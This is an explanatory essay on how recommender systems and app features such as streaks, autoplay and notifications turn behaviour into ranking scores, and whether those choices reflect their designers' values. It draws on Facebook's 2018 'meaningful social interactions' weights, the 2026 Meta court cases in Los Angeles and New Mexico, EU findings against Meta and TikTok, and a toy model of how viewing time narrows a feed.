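# How apps and recommender systems reward behaviour, and whether they encode the values of the few people who design them

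## What apps reward, and what the claim about their designers says

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Spotify, Amazon and Tinder all use one, and on most of these apps it determines what a person sees first and next. These systems reward behaviour because a post that draws comments reaches more people, and its author learns what to write next time. Other apps use simpler rewards and prompts. A language course counts consecutive days of practice, a fitness tracker displays a congratulatory message when its wearer reaches a step total, and a messaging app keeps a red badge on its icon until someone opens it.

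Somebody has to choose which behaviour an app or recommender system rewards. Critics object that young, mostly male, well-paid technologists and the executives above them make this choice for everyone else, though they are a small and unrepresentative group. This objection combines several claims, some about software and some about people, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. Separating the claims takes some knowledge of how a product turns behaviour into a number.

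### From behaviour to a score

The first recommender systems relied on users to say what they liked. GroupLens, which filtered posts on the discussion forum Usenet in the mid-1990s, collected single-keystroke ratings from readers and used the ratings of similar people to predict which posts each reader would rate highly. Netflix also began with star ratings. But most people would not rate every post they read or film they watched. Designers therefore turned to things users did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product, according to *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop with researchers, journalists and platform product managers.

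That replaced explicit preferences with implicit signals. An explicit preference is something a user says they want, through a survey, a setting or a button, such as a star rating. An implicit signal is a preference that software infers from behaviour, such as clicks or how long someone watches. Implicit signals take no effort to collect and every user produces them, but they are hard to interpret. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes this difficulty in terms of second-order desires, philosophers' term for what people want to want. If someone wishes they spent less time on their phone but keeps scrolling, the app records only the scrolling.

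Brown, following the researchers Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, describes four steps by which a platform chooses and orders the posts a user sees. Software first removes posts that break the platform's rules. It then narrows the rest, possibly millions, to about 500 that the user might plausibly care about. It scores each one, then adjusts the order so that ten posts by the same person do not fill the top of the feed.

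The scoring step is where behaviour gets its price, and the arithmetic is short. A machine-learning model estimates, for one user and one item, the probability of each of several actions: a like, a comment, watching to the end. Each action has a weight, the number that says how much it counts. The ranking score is the weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{sum of } (\text{weight} \times \text{predicted probability of action})$$

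The item with the highest score goes on top. Suppose two videos are competing for that place. Video A starts arguments. Video B explains something useful, and few viewers comment on it, but many would say afterwards that it was worth their time.

| | Comment | Finish | "Worth my time" | Score, weights 10, 1, 0 | Score, weights 1, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
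| Video B | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.22 |

With the first set of weights, a comment counts ten times as much as a finished view, and the survey answer has no weight. Video A scores 10 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.30 = 1.30, and video B scores 10 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.40 = 0.60. With the second set, A scores 0.10 + 0.30 + 3 × 0.20 = 1.00 and B scores 0.02 + 0.40 + 3 × 0.60 = 2.22, so B now ranks above A, although the viewer, the videos and the predictions are the same.

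Equal weights would not make the ranking neutral, because designers would still have to choose what to count. If they count only comments and finished views, at 1 each, B wins narrowly, 0.42 to 0.40. If they add the survey answer, also at 1, B wins easily, 1.02 to 0.60. Outsiders also can't reliably infer a company's priorities from its weights alone, because each action contributes its weight times its probability. Comments are rare on most platforms, so a large weight on them may only bring their contribution level with that of more common actions.

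Real formulas have more terms, some of them negative. The simplified one that Brown takes from Thorburn and colleagues gives a like 1 point, a comment 3, a share 10 and expected viewing time 4, then subtracts 6 times the probability that the account is fake, 7 times the probability that the item is low-quality news and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait. The positive terms measure engagement, which means measurable use of a product, such as clicks, comments, viewing time and return visits. The formula includes negative terms because no real platform ranks by engagement alone. These terms also require someone to judge what counts as low-quality news, for example.

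### Who sets the numbers

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the feed on X, separates the formula's forecasts of how a user will react from the weights given to each reaction. The weights are the platform's judgments, so they can be good or bad for some purpose but not inaccurate in the way a forecast can. The platform can also change them at will, as X did when it cut its weight on replies from 13.5 to 5.0 in the figures it published in August 2026.

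The system's purpose is its objective, the quantity that its makers build or tune it to increase. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a video platform with more than 400 million daily users, states plainly that the platform's business goals determine the weights. The platform's income includes commissions on the virtual gifts that viewers send to live-streamers and on the products that creators sell in their videos. Both commissions grow as people spend more time in the app, and the platform's central business metric is total engagement.

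*Baseline and Incremental* (2026), a paper from Meta, describes an Instagram feed whose engineers do not have to set the ranking weights by hand. They tune the weights against a few "north-star" metrics using online Bayesian optimisation, a search procedure that uses the results of earlier settings on live traffic to choose the next setting to try. They tune all the weights together, so adding a new term changes the effect of every other. In a system like this, nobody may ever have decided that a comment is worth a particular number of likes, but whoever chose the north-star metrics still made a judgment about what to reward. Some of that judgment shows in the paper's wording. Explaining why the ranking should not simply strip out a post's general popularity, the paper says that "a broadly loved post deserves reach". "Deserves" makes this a claim about merit, which someone who wanted attention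 spread more evenly would not have put this way.

Software can increase only what it can measure, and the measure never quite matches the objective. Early news recommenders used clicks on headlines to measure how valuable an article was to the user. Partnership on AI points out that clickbait exploits the difference between the two. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure changes its meaning once people make it a target. As a remedy, Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were "worth your time", and YouTube has asked how satisfied they were with its recommendations. A model then learns to predict the answers, and the prediction is added to the sum with clicks and likes, like the third column in the table above. Survey data is thin, though, because people do not open an app to fill in surveys, and those who answer differ from those who don't.

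### Defaults, notifications and the tests that decide what ships

Much of what an app rewards lies outside the ranking formula. A default is a setting that applies until the user changes it, such as autoplay, which starts the next video unless the user stops it. A notification is a message that prompts the user to return to the app. A streak is a count of consecutive days of use that resets to zero after a missed day. All three are nudges, design features that steer behaviour without forbidding options or changing prices much. A nudge can also encourage users to leave the app. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* examines, for example, a campaign in which celebrities reminded users to go to sleep.

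Default settings matter because few users change them. Workshop participants who ran recommender systems told Partnership on AI that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjust a control. This may be because the controls are bad, since it is not obvious what clicking "see less often" does. But even if ten times as many people used them, at least four users in five would still have the default settings. The reply that users can always change their settings is therefore true but weak.

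Large apps commonly use A/B tests to decide which of these features to keep. The company randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one, then compares the groups on a metric it has chosen. In an invented example, a red badge raises the average number of times people open an app from 5.0 to 5.2 a day, but the share who say in a survey that their time there is well spent falls from 61 to 58 per cent. The company will keep the badge if it decides by openings and drop it if it decides by the survey. If it never ran the survey, it wouldn't know about the trade-off. Random assignment gives good grounds for thinking that the badge caused both changes, but it doesn't help the company decide which change matters more.

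Tests of this kind are usually short, and a feature that raises use at first may tire people out after a few months. To measure slower effects, a company can keep a holdout group of randomly chosen users who don't get the feature, then compare them with everyone else months later. Holdout groups provide some of the best evidence of how an app affects people, and mostly only the companies have them.

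A long run of tests can also produce a design that no one planned. The company keeps each change that improves the metric, and after hundreds of changes the app can strongly encourage, say, late-night use, although nobody proposed that. The definition of "encode" used here therefore doesn't depend on intent: a design choice encodes a value if it favours one good over another, whether or not anyone meant it to. Philosophers dispute whether a technology can itself carry values, but this narrower sense requires only that a different choice was possible.

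*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". It argues that a recommender system may be unable to avoid the bad without some definition of the good, because it needs an objective. A rule against false news, for example, doesn't settle which true stories to show. If engagement is the wrong target, something else has to replace it, and the candidates conflict. A platform that guessed a user was ill could show them useful information early, but this would intrude on their privacy. Employees of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC helped write the paper, so the industry and its critics agree that no feed is free of values, though they disagree about whose values these are.

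### Where the critique comes from

The idea that a built thing can favour one group over another is older than the web. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that Robert Moses, the official behind much of New York's public works, had the bridges over Long Island's parkways built too low for buses, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. The story became the standard illustration of politics in a design. In *Do Politics have Artefacts*, Joerges (1999) concluded that it "turns out to be counterfactual", though he thought the parable still served a purpose in the debate over social control through material things. For anyone studying apps, it is a warning that a design can make its builder's motive easy to imagine, but that imagining a motive is not evidence of it.

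In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined bias without requiring that anyone intend it. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They traced such bias to attitudes that exist in society or in the designer before anyone writes the code, to technical constraints, and to mismatches that emerge in use when the actual users differ from the ones the designers had in mind. One of their cases was airline reservation software that listed some carriers' flights ahead of others'. Critics of feeds later raised much the same problem about how feeds rank items.

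Neither work said much about what sort of people technologists are, but Barbrook and Cameron's *The Californian Ideology* (1995) did. It described a "virtual class" of engineers, scientists and developers on the American West Coast, who were well paid and fairly free to set their own pace, but whose contracts promised no lasting job. Their beliefs combined the free-wheeling spirit of the hippies with the entrepreneurial zeal of the yuppies, and a faith that information technology would set everyone free held the two together. Barbrook and Cameron thought these beliefs came with a wilful blindness to the racism, poverty and environmental damage around the virtual class. The essay is a polemic that didn't survey what anyone in that class believed, and it predates the social media feed by a decade. *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, a 2022 chapter, argues that the hippies' "electronic agora"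 has since become largely unregulated social media, and the free marketplace an economy of surveillance. The ideology matches the design of feeds less closely than it seems to, because people who prized individual liberty above all might have been expected to give users many controls, and most users got a default feed instead.

The best-known version of the critique comes from Tristan Harris, who worked on Gmail at Google. In *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention*, a slide deck for his colleagues, Harris (2013) wrote that never before had a handful of designers at three companies (Google, Apple and Facebook) had so much influence over how millions of people spend their attention, and described them as "mostly men, white, living in SF, aged 25-35". Most of the deck is about psychology. A notification that someone has tagged a photo of you seems to offer a choice about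 whether to see the photo, when the real choice is whether to spend the next twenty minutes on Facebook. Pulling down to refresh an inbox works like a slot machine, because unpredictable rewards are the hardest to stop seeking. Harris estimated that Google shaped more than 11 billion interruptions a day, and he asked the company to batch notifications into digests by default.

Four years after the deck, Harris (2017), in *Questioning What You Do*, recalled it as saying that 50 designers in California influenced what two billion people think and do. The transcript of the deck has "a handful" and "millions", and neither version gives a source for its figures. The better evidence in this talk is Harris's memory of sitting in the room where people designed Gmail. He heard them ask whether the page should bounce when someone scrolled and how to make email more engaging, but nobody asked when email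 does a person any good. *How a handful of tech companies control billions of minds every day* (Harris, 2017) took the argument to a general audience and added Snapchat's streaks and YouTube's autoplay to the examples. The Gmail account is one man's recollection, and it is clearer evidence of inattention to users' good than of a rival set of values.

Kate Crawford, a scholar of technology and society, put the demographic point most directly, in a 2016 newspaper essay on artificial intelligence's "white guy problem". West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019), in *Discriminating Systems*, cite that essay when they write that a handful of companies and elite university laboratories develop nearly all large AI systems, and that in the West these places tend to be "extremely white, affluent, technically oriented, and male". They argue that discrimination in the workforce and discrimination in the product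 are two versions of one problem. Most of their examples are systems that treat some groups worse than others, such as image recognition that miscategorises Black faces, or an experimental Amazon hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". A feed is different because its weights can be objectionable even when its predictions are accurate for every group. The Amazon tool also complicates their argument, because it learned its preference from the company's past hiring, and Amazon's engineers tried to remove the bias and gave up. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, treat "biased programmers" and "biased data" as separate theories that call for different remedies, but critics have often conflated the two.

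### The five parts of the claim

"Designers" is used loosely here for the programmers, product managers, founders and executives who set what a product rewards. They differ a good deal in power and sometimes in outlook. The claim that apps encode the values of the few people who design them contains five assertions. The earlier ones can be true while the later ones are false, so a value audit, which examines which goods a design favours, for whom, and who decided, has to assess each assertion separately.

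1. The design rewards some behaviours over others. For any ranked feed this is true almost by definition, since a weighted sum needs weights. The open matter is which behaviours, and by how much, and a published formula or an internal company document can settle it.

2. Users change as a result. Here a formula proves nothing. People with long streaks on a language app may be the people who would have practised anyway, so the evidence has to come from random assignment, a holdout group or some accident that works like one.

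3. The choice traces to its makers' values. This is where the story of the bridges went wrong. The same weight could come from a founder's convictions, a revenue target, a run of A/B tests or a rival's feature that someone copied, and telling these apart takes emails, testimony or minutes. The finished product looks the same in every case.

4. The makers are a narrow group who differ from users. Narrowness is easy to count and difference is not. Being 28, male and resident in San Francisco is not a value, and a team can be unlike its users in age and sex while wanting much the same from a feed. Showing otherwise means asking both groups the same questions. It also means asking the right members of the first group, because a census of a company's engineers says little about the few people who approve its north-star metrics.

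5. Other makers under the same commercial pressure would have chosen otherwise. The critics' own writings are at odds here. Harris told his colleagues that successful products compete by exploiting people's weaknesses and cannot stop without sacrificing their growth. If that is right, replacing all 50 designers with a representative sample of humanity would change rather little, and the fault lies with the market. Partnership on AI reports that engagement dominates recommendation even at public-interest organisations such as the BBC, on the ground that a system nobody engages with is a system nobody uses, which suggests that the pull does not depend on advertising or on California. Still, a pull towards engagement in general leaves a lot unsettled, including whether a comment counts for ten finished views or for one. The most telling cases are those in which companies with similar business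 models set such numbers differently, or in which one company changed hands or changed its mind and stayed in business.

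## Meta: the 2018 feed formula and the court and EU cases of 2026

In January 2018 Facebook changed what its feed rewarded. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, announced that product managers would aim to help people interact with friends and family instead of helping them find relevant content. He pointed to research suggesting that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

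Inside the company, staff discussed falling engagement as another reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and people had been posting less about their own lives for years. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) traced this concern through internal memos in their Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Much of what outsiders know about the change comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress. Because she selected them as a whistleblower, they probably contain more complaints than a random sample of the company's memos would.

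### How Facebook priced a comment

The new objective was to increase "meaningful social interactions", which staff called MSI. They had little more than a month at the end of 2017 to decide how many likes a comment should count for. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's article for CNN, describes how they did it. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments to predict how many original posts people would go on to write. The weight of a comment therefore depended partly on what users said they valued and partly on how well comments kept them posting.

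The scale for the first half of 2018 had four levels. Staff could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

| Interaction | Points | Same group (× 0.5) | Strangers (× 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
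| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | 15 | 9 |

These are Metz's figures, from an internal note of December 2017. Hagey and Horwitz report the same values for likes, reactions and comments but list an RSVP at 30 points. The points measured the feed's success. Facebook then ordered posts to raise the total, so the points worked much like the weights in a ranking score.

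A comment was "significant" if it contained at least five different tokens, or roughly five different words. The reported scale did not distinguish hostile comments from sympathetic ones, so a five-word insult from a stranger earned 9 points, while an undiscounted like earned 1.

Tens of thousands of users had some say in the numbers through the survey, which makes it harder to argue that a few designers simply imposed their own tastes. But the users answered a narrow question. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that there is no mention in the note of a survey about what people post, or about the comments they might leave on other people's posts. A user may value a comment from her sister more than a like and still not want to see more of whatever makes people comment. Users also told Facebook that they put little value on having their posts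 reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. That may be why a reshare without added text earned only 5 points, while one with a few words added earned the full 30.

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that a "significant amount of internal and external research" had led to MSI, and that the company ran three tests of the scale at various strengths before launch. She also said MSI was not a "sea change", because the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

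### Angrier posts, and who refused the fixes

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were the ones that spread. His example, a BuzzFeed list titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments came from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. The company's articles on animals and self-care, meanwhile, had trouble spreading. Peretti was hardly neutral, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers and its traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year.

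Facebook's own researchers reached similar conclusions, though. In a memo that November, one of them reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they attracted more negative comments, and that the same was true of other popular publishers. By itself this is weak evidence about the formula, because an infuriating headline could produce both the clicks and the comments. Other researchers found that misinformation, "toxicity" and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new formula favoured. Data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many users said their feeds had got worse.

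Political parties told Facebook that they had changed what they posted. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had raised its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 per cent, and that the team attributed this to the algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents won the most engagement. The parties had a reason to blame Facebook for their own attack ads, but their accounts describe the mechanism the researchers feared, in which people learn to post what the feed rewards. The Journal article also cites Constella Intelligence, a risk-protection firm, which counted 43 per cent more insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months. That figure is of limited use in judging the formula's effect, because the count began with the Catalan separatist clashes of autumn 2017, before the formula existed.

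Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, since some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook. This is a fair reply to the claim that the change caused those divisions, but the researchers had made the narrower claim that the formula rewarded anger, which can be true in a country that was already angry. They had also recorded some benefits: posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

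Data scientists on the company's integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, proposed several fixes. In April 2019 one of them suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. The team later focused on a component called "downstream MSI", which Facebook used when deciding whether to show someone a post. It gave the post credit for the comments and shares it would probably collect further along a chain of reshares. A user might therefore see a post near the top of her feed because strangers were likely to argue about it.

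In early tests, false content spread less when Facebook reduced the downstream component for civic and health information. These tests are better evidence than the parties' complaints because Facebook changed the formula and observed the result. The company adopted the change for those two subjects in the spring of 2020, and was also making changes in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar.

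In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other content. In a memo to colleagues afterwards, she wrote that he was open to testing it but did not think the company could "go broad". She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told the Journal that for sensitive subjects the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

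At launch, every reaction emoji counted for 5 points, so an angry face was worth five likes. The reactions were still equal in December 2019, when an employee complained that "haha" came across as an insult on serious posts in Myanmar. By September 2020 staff had cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and they announced that it would count for nothing from about 1 October. In a proposal dated 31 July, staff wrote that they had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 was "more externally defendable" and had settled on 0.

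It is rare to see so closely how a weight is chosen. Public relations helped settle the last half-point, but it doesn't explain why staff wanted to cut the weight at all, since they said the wider revision aimed to capture more useful interactions. The cut also had limited reach, because angry people can write comments, and a comment was worth six times as much as an emoji on the original scale.

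### The Los Angeles verdict

In early 2026, a Los Angeles jury heard a lawsuit that focused more on the features surrounding the ranking formula than on the formula itself. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old user of Instagram and YouTube identified in court as K.G.M., said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers concentrated on autoplay and on infinite scroll, a feed that never ends. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled before the trial, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, both testified.

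On 25 March, the jury decided against Meta, answering yes to seven questions on Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). Jurors found that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram and that its negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also found that Meta knew, or should reasonably have known, that the design was dangerous or likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realise this. They found that Meta failed to warn users adequately, that a reasonable platform designer or operator would have given a warning, and that the lack of one was also a substantial factor in the harm.

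The verdict doesn't establish Meta's motive, because "knew or should reasonably have known" covers a careless company as well as one that understood exactly what it was doing. Nor does it settle the last part of the critics' claim, that other makers would have chosen differently. The question about a reasonable designer concerns the warnings a designer ought to have given, not the choice of features or what Meta's rivals actually did.

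The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and found YouTube's owner, Google, negligent too. Meta has to pay 70 per cent of the total, or $4.2 million, and Google $1.8 million. Meta responded that the mental health of teenagers is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can trace it to one app, ABC News reported. The verdict does not really contradict this, because a substantial factor need not be the only one. One plaintiff's case also cannot establish how Instagram affects the average teenager.

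Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that YouTube had also appealed.

Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and Meta has since settled some of the most prominent. On 26 August it reached a $17 billion agreement with US states that cut short a federal trial in California, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Zuckerberg had been expected to testify. In October Meta settled with a teenage plaintiff during her trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Such settlements can cost a company far more than a $6 million verdict, but they end cases without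 a jury deciding who designed what and why.

### New Mexico: a large payment and an unchanged algorithm

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 after his office created a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl. He said sexualised content and solicitations from predators quickly flooded the account. On 24 March 2026, one day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury set a penalty of $375 million. *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* (Moon, 2026) reports that Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta was a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. The two sums total $942 million. Meta said it would appeal.

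Besides money, Torrez had asked for stronger age verification and changes to the recommender systems, among other things. The most detailed account of what the judge refused is *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), in which The Piñon Post, a local site, summarizes a CNBC report. According to that summary, Biedscheid would not order Meta to change its algorithms because doing so could conflict with the First Amendment and with Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. He also declined to make the company end its support for end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message.

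The measures the judge ordered mostly concern users' age. Meta must keep improving its tools for estimating how old users are, and within two years it must try to build a model that better identifies children under 13. It must also make underage accounts easier to report and work with schools or a child safety organisation on a portal where administrators can flag them. The safety measures run for five years, according to *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Of the $567 million, $420 million is for treatment, and the rest pays for things such as prevention and screening.

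Torrez called the judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws still limited what his office could do to protect children online, according to Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026). Meta still decides what the feed is built to increase for a 15-year-old in New Mexico who is honest about her age.

### The European Commission asks for a different feed

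On 10 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a preliminary finding that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission said Meta had not adequately assessed the risks these features posed to users' physical and mental well-being, and had disregarded available information about how long minors used the apps at night.

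The Commission also judged Meta's existing protections inadequate. It found that users could easily dismiss the time-management tools, including those on by default for teenagers, and that parental controls worked only for parents with enough time and technical skill. One piece of evidence came from a research centre run by New York University and Northeastern University, which found that 66 per cent of Instagram's youth safety tools did not work or were too hard for young people to find, according to NYU Tandon's *Facebook and Instagram's 'Addictive Design' May Violate European Law, EU Commission Finds*.

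The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". The last change would alter the recommender's objective, though the Commission did not specify what should replace engagement. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

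In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan says he thinks the finding may not survive in court, because a public authority may punish only what the law makes reasonably clear in advance. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and it mentions adapting their design and recommender systems, but it never defines addictive design or mentions autoplay. Morgan considers action against these features overdue, but he would have the Commission consult publicly and issue guidelines first, as the Act allows, instead of setting a new design standard through cases against Meta and, five months earlier, TikTok.

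Morgan also expects the process to be slow. When the Commission investigated X, about 17 months passed between the preliminary findings and the final decision. At that pace, the Meta decision would come in December 2027, with appeals to follow. He suspects that the finding is an opening offer, meant to persuade Meta to redesign its apps voluntarily.

### Whether a design can be separated from speech

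The main objection in the United States to liability for design is that it ends up punishing speech. After the Los Angeles verdict, Meta and Google argued that the First Amendment protects a publisher's ability to carry lawful speech, and that Section 230 protects platforms from claims over users' posts. According to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP, Meta contended that K.G.M.'s addiction came from other people's messages, likes and photos on Instagram. This argument has some merit, because an endless feed would not hook anyone without content.

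Kuhl answered that the jury had heard substantial evidence of harm from Instagram's design features "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (Insurance Journal, 2026). She noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that she reached a similar conclusion about YouTube.

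Her answer works well for autoplay, which starts the next video whether it is a maths lesson or a prank. A company can switch autoplay off without removing either video. The blank-page argument proves only that the harm requires content, and a feature can still make that harm worse.

Ranking is harder because changing the weight on reshares changes which posts people see, even though the 2018 formula, like autoplay, didn't mention any subject or opinion. Republican Party leaders complained to Facebook executives about the new algorithm in June 2018, and Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, told the Journal that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative videos. Whether or not he was right, people would have made the same accusation against the government if a judge had ordered the change, so it is understandable that Biedscheid stopped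 where he did. Damages don't completely remove the difficulty either, because a company that has to pay for a design will probably change it.

### Conviction or growth

Facebook's records allow a rough test of whether the 2018 formula came from its designers' personal values. If Zuckerberg and his managers chose it because they believed time with friends was better for people than watching videos, they would probably have kept it even when they lost users because of it.

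Metz reports that in April 2018 staff found that the emphasis on meaningful social interactions (MSI) was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook's Android app each day. Researchers later wrote that the company could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video, which Zuckerberg had singled out as bad for well-being. By the end of September 2018 Facebook had identified 11 countries for a mixture of MSI and video recommendations. Early in 2019 its ranking team concluded that MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", that is, visits to the app, and that ranking public content was a better strategy. The word "tactic" suggests that the team saw MSI as a means to growth rather than a conviction.

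It is also uncertain whether people spent less time on Facebook, the sacrifice Zuckerberg had promised. Hagey and Horwitz say they did, but Metz cites a November 2019 note in which researchers listed time spent looking at the News Feed, along with revenue, among the things that had risen. Both could be true, since people could spend longer in the feed and less time elsewhere on Facebook. In either case, the number of people using Facebook each day, which the company cared about more, mostly improved.

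The talk of well-being may still have been sincere. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Someone who believes both sees no conflict between users' well-being and growth, and may never have to choose between them. But executives did have to choose in India, and again when Stepanov brought her proposal, and both times they protected the metrics. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) also quotes Meta's warning to investors that revenue could suffer if users "decrease their level of engagement".

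Kuhl described the California litigation in similar terms from early on. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), a Los Angeles Superior Court ruling on whether the claims could proceed, she wrote that the issue was whether a company may maximise "its own benefit and advertising revenue" at the expense of minors' health. After the trial she found substantial evidence that YouTube had put its profits ahead of concerns about young users' safety, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from lawyers on the winning side. "Substantial evidence" means that the jury had enough evidence to support its conclusion, which is a weaker claim than a judge's own finding about motive. The motive alleged throughout is money rather than the personal tastes of Californian engineers.

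Growth gave Facebook a reason to want more interaction, but it doesn't fully explain why the company treated every reaction emoji alike or assumed that people everywhere used the site mainly to keep up with friends. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, told Metz that people in Myanmar saw Facebook more as a news service. This gives some support to the critics' point about a narrow group, though what the designers built into the product looks more like an untested assumption about how people live than a moral view.

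Facebook employees held different views on ranking. In a May 2018 presentation, one wrote that even asking whether ranking was good felt "slightly blasphemous at Facebook". This employee argued that ranked feeds make friendship less meaningful, because adding a friend has almost no downside when the software will hide that person's dull posts. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. The data scientists who warned about reshares, and Stepanov, who took the fix to Zuckerberg, were also technologists at Facebook. They would have set the downstream weight lower, but only Zuckerberg could approve that for the whole feed.

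## TikTok's For You feed and the EU findings of 2026

TikTok's For You feed, the app's main stream of short videos, can learn from people who never write a comment or press a button, whereas Facebook's 2018 formula depended on those actions. Videos play one at a time, so the app can record how many seconds a user watches each one before swiping to the next. An hour of fifteen-second videos yields 240 such measurements. In 2026 the European Commission objected to this design twice, first to the features that keep people scrolling and then to the way the feed chooses its videos.

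### How viewing time narrows a feed

A toy feed, much cruder than TikTok's, is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the software sorts videos into four themes and starts by predicting that a new user will watch any of them for 10 seconds. After each video, it moves its estimate for that theme halfway towards the time she actually watched:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{seconds watched} - \text{old estimate})$$

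It begins with one video from each theme.

| Theme | First estimate | Seconds watched | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Football | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Cooking | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sadness | 10 | 20 | 15 |

From then on the software picks the theme with the highest estimate, so the fifth video is a sad one. She watches it for 14 seconds. The estimate for sad videos falls to 14.5, still well above comedy's 10, so the sixth video is sad too. If she keeps watching sad videos for about 14 seconds each, she will never see another theme. Cooking's low estimate rests on a single video, which may have been a dull one, and the software gathers no more evidence because it has stopped showing her cooking videos.

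Nobody programmed this software to favour sadness, and the user need not enjoy the sad videos. She may have watched that first video for 20 seconds because it worried her or because she was having a bad evening. Real recommender systems use many more signals and occasionally try other themes, so they don't settle on one theme after four videos, but viewing time still shifts their recommendations towards what users watch for longer.

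A narrow feed isn't always bad. A keen cook may be delighted to see nothing but recipes. Whether narrowing harms people depends on how closely what they watch matches what they want, and there is a model of this relationship.

### The self that watches and the self that judges

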